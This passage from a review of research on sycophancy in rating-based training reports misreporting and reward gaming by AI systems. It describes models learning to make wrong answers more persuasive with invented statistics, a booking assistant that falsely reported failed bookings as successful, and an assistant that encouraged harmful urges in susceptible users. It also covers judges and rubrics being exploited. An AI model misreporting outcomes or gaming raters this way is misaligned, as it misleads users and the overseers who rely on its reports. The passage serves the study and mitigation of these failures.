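The penalty also depends on being able to detect agreement with a false belief during training. An AI judge can often detect whether an answer agrees with the user, though Shapira and colleagues warn that selective framing makes this hard and that a model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Detecting that the belief is false is harder. For "All tests passed", the developer would need a way to detect that the tests had failed, and could then use it to mark the report as wrong directly. Shapira and colleagues don't test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure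 of agreement from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic.

### Mixed results with Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues had already optimised against the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They measured how much a model's feedback on an argument depended on whether the user liked the argument, how far its factual answers shifted towards the user's beliefs, and how often it repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

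Best-of-N sampling from up to 32 answers made the model less likely to change its factual answers or repeat a mistake about a poem. But when the same reward model was used in the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, repeating the mistake and giving biased feedback both became more common.

The theory allows for this because the outcome depends on what the starting model tends to write and how strong the optimisation is. Reinforcement learning also works on many kinds of prompt at once, so a habit rewarded on one kind might spread to others. Sharma and colleagues leave the cause open. They note that the model was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributes. But they add that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, and this one did not.

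They then found a way to reduce sycophancy without collecting new ratings. Before the reward model scored a conversation, they inserted a request from the user for truthful answers and a reply in which the assistant agreed. Best-of-N sampling consistently gave less sycophantic answers with this addition than without it.

So the reward model could already tell true answers from false ones better than its ordinary scores suggested. The raters may not have been able to, because a reward model starts out as a language model trained on a great deal of text, and it may have picked up facts there that the raters didn't know. The trick should help with popular myths, which that text covers well, but it can't help determine whether a particular program passed its tests.

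A harder trial used the misconceptions that crowdworkers had judged in the same study. A model told to agree with the user wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, though some of them corrected the user anyway. On the hardest misconceptions, an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful answer still chose a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because the sample held nothing better. Claude 2's reward model chose one about 75% of the time, so for roughly half of these misconceptions it chose a persuasive false answer over a truthful one. Across all the misconceptions, the truth-prompted version of the reward model did somewhat better than the ordinary one, but the ideal judge did much better than either.

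### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

These results all concern reward scores, but Wen and colleagues measured how people's judgement changed when a model had been trained against such scores. In their main task, a small model (Llama 2 7B) answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. They trained one version against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and another against a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments.

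Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to decide which option was right, and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. In training for that task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

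| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so the extra approval was almost entirely undeserved. With the general reward model, the detection rate fell from 53% to 30%. In the small model's first example, a drop that large would be enough to make the falsehood rate higher than the alternative instead of lower.

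The evaluators worked as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). But the trained model had become better at inventing evidence, including statistics, and it no longer switched from defending one option to defending the other within an answer. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

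The experiment with questions had a serious flaw, however. Three other researchers checked the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage, so they could judge whether an argument sounded good but not whether it was true. The model in training was given only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000, and in about 88% of cases this was too little to answer from. It therefore had almost no way to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to make its answers convincing.

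The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors would have been.

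The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model so that it would stand in for real raters, who can't read a long article for every answer they judge. The team added that developers often shorten inputs to save computing power, and that nobody had told the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving. The critics answered that the paper doesn't mention either restriction. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this experiment shows about ordinary RLHF.

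The results for human evaluators still hold after this exchange. Evaluators who had the passage and a reason to be careful approved many more of the trained model's wrong answers. But the experiment doesn't support the suggestion that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect on a model that had the information it needed. It tested a case where evaluators couldn't check the answer and the model couldn't find it, so training could improve little except how persuasive the answers were.

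A rater without the test log is in much the same position as that reward model. But a coding agent is better placed than the model in training was, because it can usually run the tests and report the result. Whether it learns to do so depends on whether an honest report gets more reward.

The criticism applies less to the programming result, because passing two tests is weak but real evidence that a program works. However, the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and the critics did not rerun it. In a separate control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

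### The GPT-4o update

A company can also train a model on its users' reactions, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two explanations, OpenAI said that focusing too much on short-term feedback had skewed the model towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The second account, published on 2 May 2025, was more specific. OpenAI wrote that each change in the update, including the new signal from users' ratings, had looked beneficial by itself, but that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Besides flattering users, the resulting model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

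An example with invented numbers shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose the main reward scores a comforting falsehood 0.05 below the truth, while the user signal scores it 0.5 above. If the developer gives the user signal a weight of 0.05, the falsehood scores 0.025 below the truth overall, and at β = 0.02 training cuts the share of falsehoods from 20% to 7%. With a weight of 0.2, the falsehood scores 0.05 above the truth, and training raises the share from the same 20% to 75%. Training can therefore make falsehoods more common even when the main reward always scores them below the truth.

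OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. None was designed to detect sycophancy, and the automated tests it did run generally looked good. The hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either, as some expert testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the approval of users in its trial than to its testers' vague doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

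User trials of this kind partly count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the new training signal. If users rewarded agreement, the same bias would have shaped the model and then made it look successful in the trials. The testers' doubts were useful because they did not depend on those ratings.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on Monday. It promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence was a tester's impression, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the user-rating data.

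### Hearts, goodbyes and invented bookings

Unlike OpenAI, Meta has published a comparison of models trained with different weights on user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta chatbot's replies would receive a heart from the user. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight on predicted hearts, and tested them with real users.

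| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Goodbyes are a clear example of training enlarging a small bias. Users tend to give a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training roughly quadrupled the share of such messages, and the most heavily optimised version's replies sometimes contained a goodbye turn after turn. The replies also became more cheerful without becoming longer.

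Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so it would have done little to stop pleasant falsehoods. They didn't measure whether the replies became less truthful. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, mostly in conversations about personal matters, so a small and unrepresentative set of reactions shaped the model for everyone.

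Real users also seem to approve of some replies that mislead them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that might distort a user's view of reality, values or actions. It found that users gave higher approval to conversations with more of this potential. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, and it came mostly from the assistant endorsing what the user already believed, seldom from outright invention. Most of the users who visibly acted on such a belief went on believing it, so they had no reason to rate the assistant down.

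The closest experiment to a false work report used simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to rate the assistant lower if it mentioned the error. Over repeated rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. At other times it talked the user out of the trip or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

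The researchers designed these users, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such ratings but doesn't measure how often people give them. Even a small share of such ratings may be enough to change an assistant's behaviour. In another task, users described harmful urges to an assistant acting as a therapist, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging those urges. The assistant learned to recognise these users and encourage their urges, while still giving the rest appropriate advice.

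This can happen because the formula for the change in share applies to each prompt separately. A falsehood that most users punish can still spread among the few who reward it, provided the model can distinguish them from other users. The average over all users would barely change. Williams and colleagues often found no increase in sycophancy on standard tests after training, and found none at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

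They tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy task, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using an AI judge to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from inventing successful bookings, but the assistant instead learned to discourage people from booking, which was harder for the judge to detect.

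## Protocols that help raters check

Training makes the falsehoods that raters miss more common, so one remedy is to help raters catch more of them. In the small model's first example, catching just over a third of the falsehoods was enough. Developers have tried several ways to raise the detection rate, including printing a source beside each claim and having two AI systems argue in front of the rater.

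### Quotations attached to answers

A rater who can't tell whether a claim is true may still be able to tell whether a passage supports it. OpenAI built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, around this idea. The model could copy passages from web pages, and then wrote an answer based on them. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave contractors pairs of answers with the passages each was based on, and collected about 21,500 comparisons. They reasoned that whether a passage supports a claim is a narrower question than whether the claim is true, so raters should answer it more accurately and agree more often.

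Contractors preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time over answers from people using the same browser. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, 75% of the model's answers were true, a higher share than GPT-3's. But the model sometimes quoted very unreliable pages. Asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

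DeepMind's GopherCite could not invent quotations, because a program restricted its quotations to text that appeared in the source. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. Answers met both standards for 80% of factual questions and 67% of requests for explanations. When the system skipped the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

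The quotations were genuine, but the answers could still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% of the same answers were true. At least 36.9% were therefore false but still judged plausible and supported. One was that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, accompanied by a quotation about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that a truthful answer would have had nothing to quote unless some web page denied that Red Bull makes wings grow. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true. They were judging whether the answers were supported, as the form had asked.

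A quotation can also mislead by what it leaves out. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that looks convincing until the reader learns that several others failed to replicate it. Coding agents can mislead in this way when they quote their own records. The agent that reported "All clean" could have quoted its genuine but filtered line of output. An assistant could also support "Your scan was clear" with a real sentence from a medical website about how often shadows are harmless.

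Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards a model for choosing passages that raters will find convincing. Ratings of evidence therefore share this weakness with ratings of answers, but the evidence at least gives raters something to check.

### Citations in current systems

Some AI companies now build citations into their products. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's Citations API, which returns the exact position of the source text behind each reference. The position shows that the text exists, but someone still has to judge whether the text supports the claim.

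Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions that required web searches. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. When the researchers let the models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%, even though the links kept working and stayed on topic.

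An AI judge made these decisions. When a citation followed several sentences, the method applied it to all of them, so some sentences may have failed because the citation was meant only for the last one. Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found accuracy of 40% to 80% for a group of research agents.

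A hurried rater may check only that a link works and leads to a page on the right topic. Most citations would pass that check whether or not they supported the claim. Search Arena voters favoured irrelevant citations nearly as much as supporting ones, so an unread citation might make a false answer more attractive (raising c) without making the falsehood easier to notice.

Reading the cited pages may not be enough either if the rater stops at the first passage that supports the claim. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied conclusions that have some support in the cited evidence but go further than the evidence as a whole justifies. In one example, an AI-written report concluded that one design for image generators was more promising than another. It cited a paper in which people preferred pictures from Emu3, a model that uses the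 favoured design, to those from a rival model. But a table in the same paper showed Emu3 scoring lower than that rival on a standard benchmark.

To find overstated conclusions, Singha Roy and colleagues had one AI agent collect passages that supported each conclusion and another collect passages that contradicted or limited it. An AI judge then compared the two collections and scored the overstatement from 1 (none) to 5. On one set of research questions, 27% of the conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, which the researchers count as materially overstated. The share was just over half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

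Overstatements can exaggerate bad news too, but "the treatment works" is a comforting one if the treatment helped only some patients. A rater who saw the passages against that claim as well as those for it would have a better chance of noticing the overstatement.

### Critiques and debate

Some protocols use a second AI system to find faults in an answer. In the simplest version, the second system writes a critique, which the rater reads before choosing. If an answer falsely claims "All tests passed," a useful critique would point to the line in the log that records a failure.

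*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find bugs in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. The paper also notes that a critic that finds more real faults tends to report more imaginary ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person.

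In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters had the story and argued for three rounds, and a program marked their quotations as verified only if they matched the text exactly. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

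| What the judge had | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

In earlier research, people who could read the stories answered 89% of a broader set of hard questions correctly. Debate therefore made up for much of the judges' disadvantage in not being able to read the stories.

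The single adviser resembles a model in ordinary RLHF, which earns approval by making its own answer convincing. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, an AI judge became less accurate with a single adviser and more accurate when it judged a debate. Extra persuasiveness helped the debater arguing for the true answer more than it helped the opponent.

The human judges were better prepared than most raters. Khan and colleagues selected 21 of 30 recruits and gave them weeks of practice. The single adviser may also have been unusually misleading, since a real assistant would probably be wrong less than half the time.

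Debate helped judges even though they lacked the source text, but they could trust the quotations. When the judge was an AI, its accuracy fell if the debaters could argue but not quote, and it did best with quotations and no arguments. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

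*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested disputed factual claims instead of questions about stories, and debate again beat a single adviser. But human judges were right only 70.1% of the time, so the 88% accuracy on the story questions may not hold for subjects on which people already have opinions.

Judges in Khan's debates had a fairly good sense of when they were right. Keeping only the judgements made with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. That implies about 77% accuracy on the rest. A developer could leave the uncertain judgements out of the training data, but the model would then get little guidance on the questions where falsehoods are hardest to catch.

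Debaters could quote from a coding agent's test log instead of a story. This could help a rater find one failure among thousands of lines, if a program checked the quotations against the log.

### AI assistance for fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI assistance on a task close to real rating work. Crowdworkers, who could search the web, judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences by splitting each into separate claims and searching for evidence. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers.

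The AI was much less reliable when it was unsure. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the valid runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of crowdworkers was right 71.3% of the time. Using the crowdworkers' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same data, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

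They then tried nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. Individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the search results and quotations the AI had found raised this to 73.3%, and no other kind of help made a significant difference.

With the evidence alone, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's verdict was correct, and was no worse where the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was correct, but made people significantly less accurate where it was wrong. They relied on the AI too much even though the page warned them that it could be wrong.

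A short debate between two versions of the AI's output that supported opposite verdicts didn't help. These raters could search the web, so they depended on the debaters less than Khan's judges had. The debate also gave them twice as much text to read as any other kind of help, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

In a further round with more ratings per sentence, combining the AI with evidence-assisted raters gave 91.3% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may have come from practice rather than the evidence, because the round was open to people who had taken part before. Later, practised raters without any help were 82.7% accurate individually and 90.3% accurate when combined with the AI. By then the evidence no longer made a significant difference, so practice may have helped raters about as much as the assistant did. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict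 and confidence made them less accurate.

This arrangement also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. By these figures, the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it judged alone. If the AI fact-checker were confident that a false claim was true, the claim would go into the training data without any person checking it.

### Briefing raters on persuasion

Raters could also learn to recognise common methods of persuasion. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analysed 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, and sorted their methods of persuasion into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority or fear. They wrote a briefing on how common each group was and which groups tended to appear together, and reminded readers that persuasive wording does not make a claim false.

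In the experiment with people, 749 American adults read the full briefing, one of its two parts, a simple prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. They then rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with the full briefing than with none, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and by close to zero for claims on familiar ones. It did not make people more suspicious of true claims.

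Even the result for unfamiliar topics is tentative. Participants read the briefing before reporting how familiar they were with the topic, and more people dropped out of the groups that had to study persuasion (15%, compared with 8% in the others).

Guo and colleagues also tested the briefing on simulated people, and the effect was more than five times as large as on real people. When GPT-4o mini played American adults with detailed profiles, the briefing widened its gap from 0.77 to 2.06 points. Simulated raters are evidently a poor guide to how much a briefing would help real ones. Teaching Gemini 2.5 Flash the methods of persuasion without the reminder backfired, because the model then rated true claims as less believable but did not lower its ratings of false ones.

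The briefing might do little against comforting falsehoods. Its central pattern combines fear, conspiracy and fabrication, but a false claim such as "All tests passed" appeals to neither fear nor conspiracy. People who rate AI work would need a different list of warning signs, such as a report of success that omits the command used to run the tests, and someone would have to test whether the list helped.

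### When AI graders replace people

The AI fact-checker made fewer mistakes than Jain's crowdworkers, but AI graders that replace human raters have weaknesses too. The AI judges in Khan's experiments favoured longer arguments and sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. Some reversed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Khan and colleagues also cite research in which AI judges favoured their own writing, though they saw no clear sign of this in their own tournament. All of these judges were models from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

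An AI grader usually follows a rubric, or set of written criteria, which can reward comforting answers by accident. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

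For each value, the researchers trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one with a grader that emphasised the value and one with a grader that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the others, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference went in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

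A neutral rubric gave 37.89%, so emphasising the values added only about two points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had also picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, some differences were positive and others negative. But the effect was still growing when training stopped, having risen from 1.66 points at step 500 to 2.95 at step 1,000, so longer training might have increased it further.

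A developer can read a rubric and add a rule that supportive answers must still correct factual errors, which is much easier than finding and changing the unspoken preferences of hundreds of raters. But even with a good rubric, an AI grader that sees only the two reports has no more evidence about the test results than a crowdworker does. It needs the log or permission to run the tests.

### Claims that nobody can check

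All of these methods need something to check a claim against. If no record shows whether the tests passed and nobody can run them again, an AI assistant helping a rater can't find any evidence, and a debater can deny the report but not disprove it. The same is true when an AI tells a grieving person that a relative did not suffer. These methods also don't directly change k, the chance that raters who notice a falsehood choose it anyway.

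When nobody can check, d is zero and the false answer's win rate equals c. In Thaler's second experiment, c was about 0.55, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2. Under the assumptions of the earlier training example, with β = 0.1, this gap would increase comforting falsehoods of this kind from 20% of a model's answers to 65%.

If the honesty a model learned on checkable claims carried over to uncheckable ones, falsehoods among the latter would increase less. Otherwise, a developer who measured only checkable claims could see falsehoods becoming rarer while undetectable ones became more common.

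## Protocols that change what is rated and when

Even when raters can't check a pleasing claim, a developer can avoid rewarding it by collecting ratings after the consequences are known or by leaving unchecked claims out of the score.

### Rating after the consequences are known

A shopper who asks an assistant whether a television has an 8K screen usually rates the conversation before the television arrives. The rating therefore depends on how good the shopper expects the television to be, and the assistant can raise that expectation by saying yes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary RLHF rewards assistants for doing this. The shopper is wrong about what will happen next, whereas the rater in Lang's model couldn't see everything the agent had already done.

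Liang and colleagues' remedy is a hindsight rating, which the rater gives after learning how things turned out. Waiting for real consequences can be slow and sometimes harmful, so they simulate them. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy one of three products. A language model then works out the result, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed. The customer learns this result before saying which of two assistants gave better service. The result of buying a product doesn't depend on the assistant's description of it, so the assistant can't improve that result by exaggerating the product's features.

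The researchers trained small Llama models in this way to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The assistant could see each product's true features, but the customer could not. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Any other purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

In the shopping task, training Llama 2 7B on immediate ratings brought satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average purchase score was −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and the purchase score was 0.18. The purchase score was still 0.12 when the assistant's own small model simulated the results instead of a much larger one. In one conversation, an assistant trained on immediate ratings told a customer that a $1,010 television had an 8K screen, although its listing gave no resolution.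 The assistant trained on hindsight ratings recommended a $1,438 television that did have an 8K screen.

A language model gave all the ratings used in training. Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on 200 people, who asked about products, decided whether to buy one and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

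| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings barely distinguished the two assistants, although one left them much worse off. Once they knew the result, they rated that assistant more than a point lower. This is good evidence that hindsight changes human ratings, at least for simple purchases, but no model was trained on people's hindsight ratings. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated rater with people on ten choices between two shops, and it agreed with the majority every time. A rater that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it on all ten about 6% of the time.

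A hindsight rating can also miss whatever the rater never finds out. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 one also had them. The customer bought the $950 model and would have learned only that it had adjustable racks, so even a hindsight rating could have been high.

### When the outcome comes late or never

A developer can rerun an agent's tests within minutes, but a hidden fault may take months to appear. Someone who hears that a relative did not suffer may never find out whether it was true.

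Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as the rater sees further into the future. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping after N steps leaves out at most a share γ^(N+1) of the total possible value. Stopping after 20 steps leaves out at most 11% when γ = 0.9, but up to 81% when γ = 0.99. Looking only a short way ahead is therefore a poor guide when distant consequences matter.

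A developer who can't wait for every outcome could rate a random sample of answers later, once their outcomes are known. Partial checks can be enough in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of news outlets, but this proposal is untested in AI training.

People also tend to see only the results of choices they make. Participants in Liang's study who bought nothing learned nothing more. If an assistant had wrongly told them that no television had an 8K screen, they would have left without discovering the mistake. Hindsight ratings may therefore correct false good news better than false bad news. This could teach an assistant to discourage people, as the booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do.

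Simulated outcomes also can't reveal facts that the simulator lacks. Suppose nobody has checked a medical scan, and the simulator has only the information that 80% of scans are clear. Whatever this scan showed, the simulator would contradict "Your scan was clear" 20% of the time and "Your scan showed a shadow" 80% of the time. Training would then favour saying the scan was clear, whether or not it was.

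Even a real outcome can lower an honest adviser's rating, as in the second trial by Tanco and colleagues. Raters could instead compare two reports about the same event, so that a bad outcome would count equally against both, but this is also untested.

### Asking about truth separately

A developer could ask raters to mark each claim as true, false or "cannot verify", then ask separately about clarity and tone, rather than asking only which answer is better. The two-part ratings of GopherCite's answers came close to this.

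A separate score for truth also gives zero reward a fixed meaning, which it lacks on the Bradley-Terry scale. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable rule from Kalai and colleagues. A model gets 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence above which it should answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3. When a model is exactly 75% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for declining.

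The same numbers can show the effect of a "cannot verify" mark if a developer used raters' marks to score claims. Suppose raters mark a false claim "false" with probability d.

- If they mark it "cannot verify" the rest of the time, its average score is −3d, which is never above zero.
- If they mark it "true" the rest of the time, its average score is (1 − d) − 3d = 1 − 4d, which is positive whenever d is below 25%.

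How raters handle claims they can't check therefore matters a great deal. A rule like Wilde's, which counts ambiguous claims as true, could reward falsehoods that raters doubted.

If raters cannot see the test log, they should mark both "All tests passed" and "Two tests failed" as "cannot verify" and score them zero. Raters then reward neither report, so in the earlier training example, falsehoods would stay at 20% of answers instead of becoming more common. However, an agent could earn a point by attaching the log to a true report, because raters could then confirm it.

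The question about clarity and tone could lead raters to reward comforting falsehoods again, because a rater who believes that the tests passed may like everything else about the report more. To prevent this, the developer could hide unverified claims from a second group of raters, who would judge the rest. The full scheme is untested and would fail if raters guessed instead of choosing "cannot verify". The crowdworkers in Resnick's study rarely chose a similar option.

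### Paying raters on planted items

Payment can encourage raters to admit that they don't know. But *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) points out that if admitting it pays as much as answering, raters may never answer.

*Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) bases workers' bonuses on questions with known answers hidden among the others. Each correct answer to a hidden question multiplies the bonus by 1/T, where T is a chosen confidence threshold. A skipped question leaves the bonus unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. If a worker has probability p of being right, answering multiplies the bonus by p/T on average, so it raises the expected bonus only when p is above T.

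For example, with T = 0.75, each correct answer multiplies the bonus by 4/3. Starting from $1, a worker who gets three planted questions right earns $2.37. One who gets two right and skips the third earns $1.78, and anyone who gets any wrong earns no bonus.

Shah and Zhou tested their scheme on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with more than 900 pairings of workers and tasks. Error rates fell significantly at the same or lower cost. The scheme needs questions with a definite answer, such as whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge.

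Preferences between AI answers are harder to check because careful raters can disagree. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying raters a base salary, plus a bonus if they do well enough on planted comparisons. Its theory suggests that the planted comparisons should have a highly certain answer and look like ordinary ones. In an experiment on the recruitment site Prolific, such comparisons revealed raters' behaviour better than a standard attention check.

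*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing whether a rater's choices are consistent with one another. But this would not expose a preference for good news, because a rater who always picks the happier report is consistent.

To catch that preference, a developer could run the tests privately and plant reports it knows to be true or false. Half of the good news and half of the bad news should be true, because raters would learn to reject good news if most of it were false. Raters who don't have the test log should earn their bonus by choosing "cannot verify". No one has tested planted items for this use. Paying raters also doesn't give them the evidence they lack, and the specialists in Huang's study missed many errors even with pay at stake.

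### Short and vague answers

A model can avoid penalties for false claims by making fewer claims. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer the main part of its reward only if an AI judge found every claim supported. On questions about supplied documents, this raised the share of fully supported answers by MiMo-7B, a small model, from 35% to 79%, but the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 5.4.

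An answer with fewer claims is more likely to be fully supported, which makes it tempting to claim less. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being supported, an answer with 14 claims is fully supported 23% of the time, and one with five claims 59% of the time. In their evaluation, Wang and colleagues counted an answer with no claims as correct.

Their reward already included a penalty for thin answers, and they tried two alternatives to it. Rewarding answers that an AI judge found more informative than the original model's did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly made answers longer but less accurate than under any other version of the penalty.

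A model can also fill its answers with true but irrelevant facts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding only the accuracy of claims raised accuracy by 24.7 percentage points, but the new answers won 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all the gain in accuracy.

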